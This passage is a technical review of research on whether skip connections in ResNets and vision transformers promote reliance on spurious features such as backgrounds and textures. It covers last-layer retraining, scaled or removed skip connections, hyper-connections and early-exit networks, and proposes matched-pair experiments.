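Tsoy and Konstantinov recovered most of the accuracy lost to a watermark by retraining only the last layer, so the core features were largely intact. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced this method, which needs only a small set of images in which the spurious correlation does not hold.

Izmailov and colleagues used the method to test ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. They compared standard training with group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of training to minimize the worst group's error. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

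| Dataset | Standard training | Standard, new last layer | Group DRO | Group DRO, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| Satellite images | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, replacing the last layer with a newly trained one after standard training gave almost all the benefit of group DRO. The researchers conclude that group DRO mainly changes how the last layer weights the features and hardly improves the features themselves. These ResNets relied on spurious features even though the core features had reached the classifier, so the skip connections had not blocked the core features.

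The test is less informative about how a network learns core features. Izmailov and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds, gave it a new last layer, and got 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. When they fine-tuned the whole network first, this rose only to 92.9%, so most of the useful features came from ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds from random weights was not competitive, even with a new last layer. For this reason, they advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

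Across architectures, the networks with the best average accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA also did best on the worst group after their last layer was retrained. Before retraining, the relationship was much weaker, and many networks scored about 20% on the worst group in Waterbirds whatever their average accuracy. An architecture can therefore have better core features than another and still appear equally unreliable because of its last layer.

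*Freeze then Train* (2022) reports that retraining works less well when the core feature is only a small part of the representation, because the new classifier has to amplify it. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that retraining reduces the weight on the units that compute the spurious feature but leaves those units in the network. *BiasFlow* (2026) argues that high accuracy on the worst group does not prove that a network's features are free of the spurious cue.

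### The size of each effect

The strength of the correlation can matter as much as any of these choices. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a texture over each CIFAR-10 picture and varied how often it matched the label. They trained simple classifiers on seven fixed sets of features, including those of ResNets and transformers, and tested them on pictures where object and texture indicated different classes. On average, the classifiers chose the object's class for 56.9% of these pictures when the texture had matched the label at chance (10%) in training, 44.9% when it had matched 75% of the time, and 11.4% when it had always matched. Most of the drop came between 75% and 100%, as the remaining counterexamples disappeared from the training data.

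In another experiment, they trained a small convolutional network and a small attention network on textured digits, then trained both further on digits with a highly predictive texture. The next table compares the effects of different changes within this experiment and two others. In the rows for Izmailov and colleagues, the task is to judge whether two sentences contradict each other, and words such as "never" are the spurious feature. BERT and DeBERTa are text transformers. All effects are changes in accuracy, measured on conflicting pictures for Park and colleagues and on the worst group for the others.

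| Study | Change | Held fixed | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | ResNet-50 to small transformer | Larger pretraining set | +10 |
| Ghosal and colleagues | ResNet-50 to small transformer | Smaller pretraining set | −17 |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Smaller to larger pretraining set | ResNet-50 | +12 |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Smaller to larger pretraining set | Small transformer | +39 |
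| Izmailov and colleagues | BERT-Base to DeBERTa-Large | Both pretrained | +15 |
| Izmailov and colleagues | Random weights to pretrained | BERT-Base | +40 |
| Izmailov and colleagues | New last layer | Pretrained BERT-Base | +8 |
| Park and colleagues | Convolution to attention | 25% match in first training | +32 |
| Park and colleagues | Convolution to attention | 100% match in first training | +45 |
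| Park and colleagues | 100% to 25% match | Convolutional network | +60 |
| Park and colleagues | 100% to 25% match | Attention network | +47 |

Architecture can have a large effect, as the digit experiment shows, but it helps in some cases and hurts in others. More pretraining, a weaker correlation and a new last layer helped in every row. The size of each effect depends on how much the researchers changed the setting. Going from a perfect match to a 25% match is an extreme change, and a smaller change might have mattered less than the architecture.

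Architecture may hardly matter when the cue is perfect and training is long. Park and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 for 48 epochs on CIFAR-10 images with a highly predictive texture. After training, both networks classified every conflicting image by its texture, regardless of their earlier training.

In the audio results, the choice of classification method also affected the gap between familiar and shifted tests more than the choice of network did. With features from CLAP, a large pretrained audio model, the gap ranged from 1.8 to 13.7 points across classification methods. With one standard method, it ranged from 8.3 to 13.0 points across four large pretrained models. Tsoy and Konstantinov similarly found that the dataset explained more of the variation in where networks encode a cue than the architecture did.

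*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) used four fixed networks from two architecture families, with three kinds of pretraining, on Waterbirds and CelebA. With standard training of the last layer, worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84%. The starting features and the dataset can therefore make a large difference together, but these results can't be used to separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining.

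### Why rankings conflict

Suhail and Sethi found that transformers relied on a planted cue more than convolutional networks did, while Park and colleagues found that an attention network relied on one less. Suhail and Sethi's cue was the position of a white square, which is easy to read from positional encodings. Park and colleagues used digits with a texture, which convolutional filters detect well. Each ranking may therefore reflect how easily a particular architecture detects a particular cue.

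The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of networks even within one experiment. In the audio study, the standard method had a gap of 10.8 points with Conv64 and 13.0 with AudioMAE, a large pretrained model, so by that measure Conv64 relied less on the background. But AudioMAE was better in the conditions that mattered, classifying 80% of the shifted recordings correctly, compared with 61% for Conv64.

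Training details also affect the results. Three teams fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, using standard training on Waterbirds. Accuracy on the worst group was 34.4% in Zhang, Pang and Mauw's experiment, 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' and 68.9% in Izmailov and colleagues'. This 34.5-point range is larger than the gap Ghosal and colleagues found between the transformer and the ResNet of similar size with either pretraining set.

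## Weakening or removing the skip path

Weakening or removing the skip connections in one network, while leaving the rest alone, tests their effect more directly than comparing architectures that differ in many ways. Researchers have done this repeatedly since 2016, but mainly to study how well networks train and how good their features are.

### Cause or enabler

Skip connections are a cause of reliance on spurious features if changing them, while keeping the data, the training method and the rest of the network the same, changes the amount of reliance. They are an enabler if they provide a route that the network may or may not use, depending on the data and training.

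The two claims overlap, because an enabler also changes how much a network relies on spurious features whenever the network learns to use the skip path, but their predictions differ. If skip connections are a general cause, adding them should increase reliance for most cues and training methods. If they are only an enabler, adding them should increase reliance only when early layers can detect the cue and using it improves performance on the training data. Neither claim implies that skip connections are necessary, since networks without them also learn spurious features.

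The way to test both claims is to train a matched pair, two networks alike in everything except that one has skip connections. Each network trains once on clean data and once on skewed data, and the effect of the skip connections is the difference in excess clean error:

effect = excess clean error of the residual network − excess clean error of the plain network

A positive effect means that the skip connections increased the harm from the skew under the conditions tested. To learn whether the effect is general, researchers would have to repeat the test with local and widespread cues, rare and common skews, and training methods that discourage reliance on the cue.

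The watermark, background and portrait skews that Tsoy and Konstantinov used on VGG-11 and ResNet-18 would suit this test. The plain network should have no skip connections, because no single layer accounted for the harm in their networks.

### Three possible results

The error rates in this table are invented to show how the test works.

| Case | Residual, clean | Residual, skewed | Plain, clean | Plain, skewed | Effect in points |
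|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 25% | 5% | 15% | +10 |
| B | 5% | 25% | 12% | 32% | 0 |
| C | 5% | 25% | 12% | 42% | −10 |

In case A, the two networks perform equally well on clean data, but the skew raises the residual network's error by 20 points and the plain network's by 10, so the skip connections doubled the excess error.

In case B, the plain network trains worse than the residual network. Skewed training raises both networks' error rates by 20 points, so the effect of the skip connections is zero. The plain network's error rate after skewed training is 32%, compared with 25% for the residual network, but the same 7-point gap was present after clean training. Comparing only the error rates after skewed training could wrongly suggest that skip connections protect against the spurious feature.

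In case C, the skip connections seem to reduce reliance by 10 points, but the difference could instead come from the plain network's poor training. A network that has trouble learning the objects gains more from an easy cue, as with VGG-11, and subtracting the clean error does not fully correct for this.

A third training run for each network, using only the few unskewed pictures, would help. If the plain network does much worse than the residual one on this small set, its difficulty in learning the objects could explain case C. A cue-conflict test would also help.

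The effect is also harder to estimate precisely than a single error rate, because it combines four of them. If each error rate is an average over several runs with a standard error of 0.5 points, and the runs are independent, the effect has a standard error of √(4 × 0.5²) = 1 point.

### Shrinking the skip connections with depth

Zhang and colleagues, whose 2024 paper argued that skip connections hold back abstraction, weakened them gradually instead of removing them. In the later, revised version of the paper, each block multiplies its input by a factor αᵢ between 0 and 1 before adding its output:

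xᵢ = αᵢxᵢ₋₁ + Fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁)

For three blocks, this gives:

x₁ = α₁x₀ + F₁(x₀)

x₂ = α₂x₁ + F₂(x₁) = α₁α₂x₀ + α₂F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁)

x₃ = α₁α₂α₃x₀ + α₂α₃F₁(x₀) + α₃F₂(x₁) + F₃(x₂)

The input is multiplied by every factor, the first block's output by all but the first, and the last block's output by none. When every factor is 1, the result is the ordinary residual sum, in which all terms have equal weight. Factors below 1 reduce the weight of the earliest features most.

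The factors fall in a straight line from near 1 to a minimum, α_min, at the last of n blocks:

αᵢ = 1 − (1 − α_min) × i/n

With 12 blocks and a minimum of 0.6, αᵢ = 1 − i/30, so the input's remaining weight is:

29/30 × 28/30 × 27/30 × … × 18/30 ≈ 0.047

Zhang and colleagues used a vision transformer, which has two skip connections per block, one around the attention step and one around a small fully connected network. They weakened both, so the input's weight is 0.047², or about 0.0022. The output of the sixth block keeps a weight of about 0.01.

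These weights apply only to the direct copy of each feature. A block can still learn an F that passes its input on, or that produces larger outputs to make up for the weaker skip connections. Zhang and colleagues saw the size of the features grow rapidly early in training when the minimum weight was 0.7 or less, and suspected that these larger outputs were the cause. They controlled the growth by initializing the last layer of each F to zero. Training became unstable when the minimum was 0.4 or less.

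### Better features for masked autoencoders

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment used a masked autoencoder, a network trained without labels to fill in hidden parts of pictures. An encoder turns the visible parts into features, and a decoder reconstructs the missing pixels from them. After training, the researchers tested how well the encoder's features could classify ImageNet photographs.

| Test | Standard skip connections | Weakened skip connections |
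|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 27.4% | 63.9% |
| Linear probe | 67.8% | 72.7% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 83.6% | 82.9% |

The nearest-neighbour test labels a picture using the 20 training pictures with the most similar features. Every feature counts towards the similarity, so colours and textures unrelated to the class can distort the result, whereas a linear probe can learn to give them little weight. The gain was much larger on the nearest-neighbour test than with the linear probe, which suggests that the standard encoder already held much of the class information, mixed with low-level detail that dominated the comparison.

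The advantage disappeared when fine-tuning could change every layer, and the standard network did slightly better. Zhang and colleagues consider this test a poor measure of the original features because fine-tuning can change them a great deal. But it is the most relevant of the three tests to shortcut learning in classifiers, because classifiers such as the ResNets trained on Waterbirds also adjust all their layers to predict labels.

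Unlike the standard network, the modified network in the table also has links that carry features from several encoder blocks straight to the decoder. Zhang and colleagues added them because a decoder needs fine detail to reconstruct pixels, and an encoder with weakened skip connections would otherwise have to preserve that detail through all its blocks. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, removing these links lowered the modified network's linear probe accuracy from 83.6% to 61.5%. The standard network reached 76.5%, so weakening the skip connections without adding the links did harm.

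Other experiments in the paper, on diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures by removing noise, support a separate benefit from the weaker skip connections. A score of the statistical difference between generated and real pictures was 17.2 for the standard network, 16.5 with the added links alone, and 11.8 with both the links and weaker skip connections.

Two simpler scaling methods in the masked autoencoder support the same conclusion. Multiplying only each block's output by √0.5 left the probe's accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.9%. Multiplying the whole sum of the skip path and the block's output by √0.5 raised it to 82.6%. The second method scales early features down again at every later addition, so they become weaker relative to late ones, whereas the first scales all the blocks' outputs equally.

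The researchers also made the factors learnable. The learned values ranged from 0.32 to almost 1, with no clear pattern across depth, and the probe reached 79.5%. The product of all 24 values is about 0.0006, so training weakened the direct copy of the input even more than the fixed schedule did. Training can therefore weaken skip connections when their weights are adjustable, though how much it does so presumably depends on the task.

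These results support the idea that skip connections in masked autoencoders let low-level detail bypass deeper processing. The training task rewards keeping this detail, and the skip connections make that easy. A classifier, by contrast, can discard any detail that does not help predict the label.

The results do not measure reliance on spurious features. The masked autoencoder trained without labels, so it could not learn during that training which cues predict them. The tests used ordinary ImageNet photographs, in which the background can be a helpful cue. Higher accuracy could therefore come from better recognition of objects, better use of backgrounds, or both.

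Zhang and colleagues included one experiment with an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on a small part of ImageNet. Weakening its skip connections, with a minimum factor of 0.7, raised test accuracy from 93.6% to 94.4%. This network is very similar to the ones in the planted-cue experiments, so training both versions on Tsoy and Konstantinov's skews would be a simple way to measure how weaker skip connections affect reliance on spurious features.

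*Improving Model Representation and Reducing KV Cache via Skip Connections* (2025) tested the opposite change by feeding features from the first layer of a small vision transformer directly into its deeper layers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fell, perhaps because the barely processed features disrupted the gradual development of more complex ones. Easier access to early features can therefore hurt a classifier even on ordinary images, though the experiment included no planted cue.

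The evidence on links between encoder and decoder is mixed. *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections* (2026) found better features in one diffusion transformer with such links than in one without, but a second network with links did not consistently do better. The networks probably also differed in training time. In *Structured Residual Connectivity Matters for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), adding fixed links barely changed the results.

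### The cost of weaker skip connections

The 2016 paper by He and colleagues shows why few designers weaken skip connections. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and altered the skip connection in each of its 54 blocks. In some versions they used a gate, a value g between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the block's input. The table gives the median test error of five runs.

| Input multiplied by | Block output multiplied by | Test error |
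|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 1 | 6.61% |
| 0 (no skip connections) | 1 | Over 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Over 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.35% |
| 1 − g | g | 8.70% at best |
| 1 − g, starting near 0.5 | 1 | 12.86% |
| 1 − g, starting near 1 | 1 | 6.91% |

Replacing each skip connection with a 1×1 convolution gave an error of 12.22%. Randomly dropping half of the values on the skip connections gave an error above 20%.

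The networks with gates or convolutions could have matched the standard network by learning to pass the input on unchanged, but they had higher errors on both training images and new ones. Kaiming He and colleagues concluded that the problem was in training the networks, not in what they could compute.

Scaling down the skip connections weakens the gradient as well as early features. If every skip connection multiplies its input by λ, the gradient that returns directly through n blocks is multiplied by λⁿ. With 54 blocks and λ = 0.5, that factor is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so practically all of the gradient has to pass through the layers inside the blocks. In the most successful gated version, the skip multipliers started at about 0.9975, which leaves 87% of the direct gradient after 54 blocks.

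Zhang and colleagues' network avoided this problem because it was shallower and its skip connections weakened gradually. A constant factor of about 0.89 in each of He and colleagues' 54 blocks would give the same total weight, 0.0022, and is far milder than the 0.5 they used. The results are therefore compatible. Moderate weakening can improve some networks, but strong weakening prevents a very deep network from learning properly.

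The 110-layer network would be a poor choice for testing reliance on spurious features. Its plain version had an error rate above 20% on clean pictures, so any comparison would risk the ambiguity of case C. The 18-layer pair from the 2015 paper does not have this problem.

Some pairs of small networks are also unequal. Liu and Goh's plain version of ResNet-18 was less accurate than the residual one and took 210 minutes to train instead of 24, although the two had nearly the same number of weights. Such a large gap in training time may mean that something else differed between the runs, such as the hardware.

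### Deep plain networks that train well

A fair comparison between plain and residual networks is also possible at greater depth. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, trained a 50-layer plain network that nearly matched the accuracy of the corresponding ResNet on ImageNet.

To stop stacked ReLU layers from making different pictures look alike, they used a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a slope s. If the features of two pictures have a similarity of 0 before a very wide layer, their similarity afterwards is:

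(1 − s)² / (π(1 + s²))

A slope of 0, which is the ordinary ReLU, gives 0.32, and a slope of 0.5 gives 0.06. The researchers chose the slope so that unrelated pictures would remain distinguishable after the last layer.

Their plain network also had no normalisation layers, so comparing it with a standard ResNet would not isolate the effect of skip connections. The same method works for ResNets without normalisation, so a matched pair could omit normalisation and use leaky ReLUs with the same slope. Keeping the slope equal matters because activation functions affected reliance on the spurious feature in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

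The formula that Zhang, Botev and Martens analyse for residual networks would also allow a graded test:

y = wx + √(1 − w²) F(x)

Setting w to 0 gives a plain network, and raising it towards 1 strengthens the skip connections. The square root keeps the overall size of the features stable. If skip connections cause reliance on a cue, excess clean error should change steadily as w increases, provided all the networks perform about equally well on clean data. A steady trend over several values of w would be more convincing than a difference between two networks, which could result from chance variation in training.

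### Transformers without skip connections

Removing skip connections is harder in transformers. Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues found in *Always Skip Attention* that the attention step fails to train without a skip connection, while the other parts of a vision transformer lose only some accuracy. They note that older convolutional networks perform well without them.

Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting the Skip*, solved this problem by choosing different starting weights. Their vision transformers without skip connections trained stably and beat strong residual ones at tasks that require a prediction for each part of an image. They report that the networks without skips learned a richer hierarchy of features. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) found that the number of independent directions in the features of nine-layer vision transformers shrinks when skip connections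 are absent.

In *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026) removed the skip connections from the encoder of a diffusion transformer. They also changed the starting weights, and summed the outputs of all the encoder's blocks so that the decoder still received fine detail. To isolate the effect of removing the skip connections, they made the other two changes to a network that kept its skip connections.

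| Encoder | Linear probe | Finding objects | Labelling regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 blocks | 59.6% | 42.5% | 50.5 |
| Original with the other two changes, 20 blocks | 60.4% | 42.1% | 43.1 |
| No skip connections, 12 blocks | 60.9% | 58.4% | 57.0 |

The linear probe predicts the class of an ImageNet photograph. In the second test, a program uses the similarity between patches to draw a box around the main object, and the score is the share of boxes that match the true box well enough. The third test scores how accurately a simple classifier labels each region of a picture, from 0 to 100.

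Removing the skip connections appears to have caused the large gains in finding objects and labelling regions, because the other two changes gave no gain on either test. Encoder depth does not explain these gains either, since an original encoder with 12 blocks did no better than the one with 20. The small gain on the linear probe appears to depend less on removing the skip connections, because the network that kept them came within half a point of the one without them.

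Ji, Martens and Lucey suggest that when low-level detail persists, patches resemble each other because they look alike locally rather than because they belong to the same object. Separating objects from backgrounds more clearly might not fix the problem in Waterbirds, because a network could separate the bird from the water perfectly and still classify the picture by the water if the water predicted the label in training.

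*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models with and without skip connections tolerate quantization, which stores a network's numbers less precisely to save memory and communication. Residual transformers developed a few unusually large values, much like the peaked feature maps in Wang and colleagues' ResNets, and lost more accuracy when quantized. Plain transformers, which have no skip connections, avoided these extremes but were slightly less accurate at full precision. According to the paper, the method from *Cutting the Skip* had worked poorly beyond 12 layers, but better starting weights and a different optimiser made it possible to train 24-layer plain models.

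### More streams instead of weaker ones

The best-known recent redesigns keep the skip path and widen it. In hyper-connections, a network carries several parallel copies of its running features, called streams. As *xHC* (2026) describes the design, each layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams, writes its output back to them, and mixes them with one another:

new streams = H × old streams + output of the layer, shared among the streams

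H is a table of learned mixing weights. If nothing limits these weights, features can grow or fade as they pass through many layers. A gain of 10% per layer would multiply a feature by 117 after 50 layers, and a loss of 10% would reduce it to 0.5% of its original size.

To prevent this, *mHC* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) restricts the mixing weights. None can be negative, and every row and column of H must add up to 1. Suppose a feature has a value of 6 in one stream and 2 in another, and each stream keeps three quarters of its own value and takes a quarter of the other's. The new values are 5 and 3, and the total is still 8. Mixing therefore redistributes early features among the streams without reducing their total, whereas Zhang and colleagues' method is designed to make them fade.

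If the case against skip connections is right, this design should do little to reduce reliance on spurious features, because the total of the early features persists at full strength. But several streams might let a network keep early and late features apart. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) goes further by training different streams for different objectives. Tracing a cue through a network with several streams may be harder, because most methods for interpreting transformers assume a single stream, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out.

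None of these studies measured reliance on spurious features, whether they weakened the skip connections, removed them or added more streams. Their evidence is about training, accuracy, feature quality and the amount of computation required.

### Early exits on a ResNet

One redesign of ResNet has been tested with spurious features, but it keeps the skip connections. *OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) adds classifiers, called exits, partway through a ResNet-18. The network can classify an easy picture at an early exit and pass a harder one to deeper layers. Each exit has two convolutional layers and a gate that learns to predict whether the exit's answer is correct. Training also penalises the exits for using more regions of the picture than they need.

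The researchers used three datasets. Biased MNIST contains handwritten digits with six spurious features, including the digit's colour, its size and the letters around it. In training, each feature matches the digit 95% of the time. COCO-on-Places puts objects on backgrounds that usually match their class. BAR contains photographs of actions, such as climbing, whose settings change between training and testing. The table gives accuracy on test pictures where the training correlations no longer hold.

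| Network | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 36.8% | 35.6% | 51.3% |
| ResNet-18 with early exits and the region penalty | 65.0% | 43.4% | 52.6% |
| Only one exit, at the end | 35.9% | 35.0% | – |
| Early exits without the region penalty | 48.2% | 37.1% | – |

The gains on the first two datasets are large, but the difference on BAR is smaller than the variation between runs. The gains do not come from higher general accuracy. The modified network was about a point less accurate than the standard one on COCO-on-Places pictures with the usual backgrounds, and half a point less accurate on 100 ordinary ImageNet classes.

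The improvement also varied between cues. In Biased MNIST, the standard network recognised 87.2% of digits of the usual size for their class and 31.3% of the others, a gap of 56 points. With early exits and the region penalty, the gap was 33 points. The gap for the surrounding letters fell from 11 points to almost zero, perhaps because the penalty discouraged the network from using anything outside the digit.

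This result is evidence against the argument that easy access to early features promotes shortcut learning. Reliance on the spurious features fell even though the exits gave intermediate features a much shorter route to the output, and the network classified about 60% of the Biased MNIST images at the first available exit. A short route can apparently help when the core feature is simple enough to recognise early, as the shape of a digit may be.

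Both networks had skip connections, so comparing them does not show what those connections contributed. The exits also changed training, because later exits gave more weight to pictures that were difficult for earlier ones, which would tend to include those that break the correlations. Weighting all pictures equally lowered accuracy on COCO-on-Places to 40.8% but raised it slightly on Biased MNIST, to 66.3%, so this weighting cannot explain the whole improvement. Adding the same exits and penalty to matched networks with and without skip connections would show whether the benefit depends on those connections.
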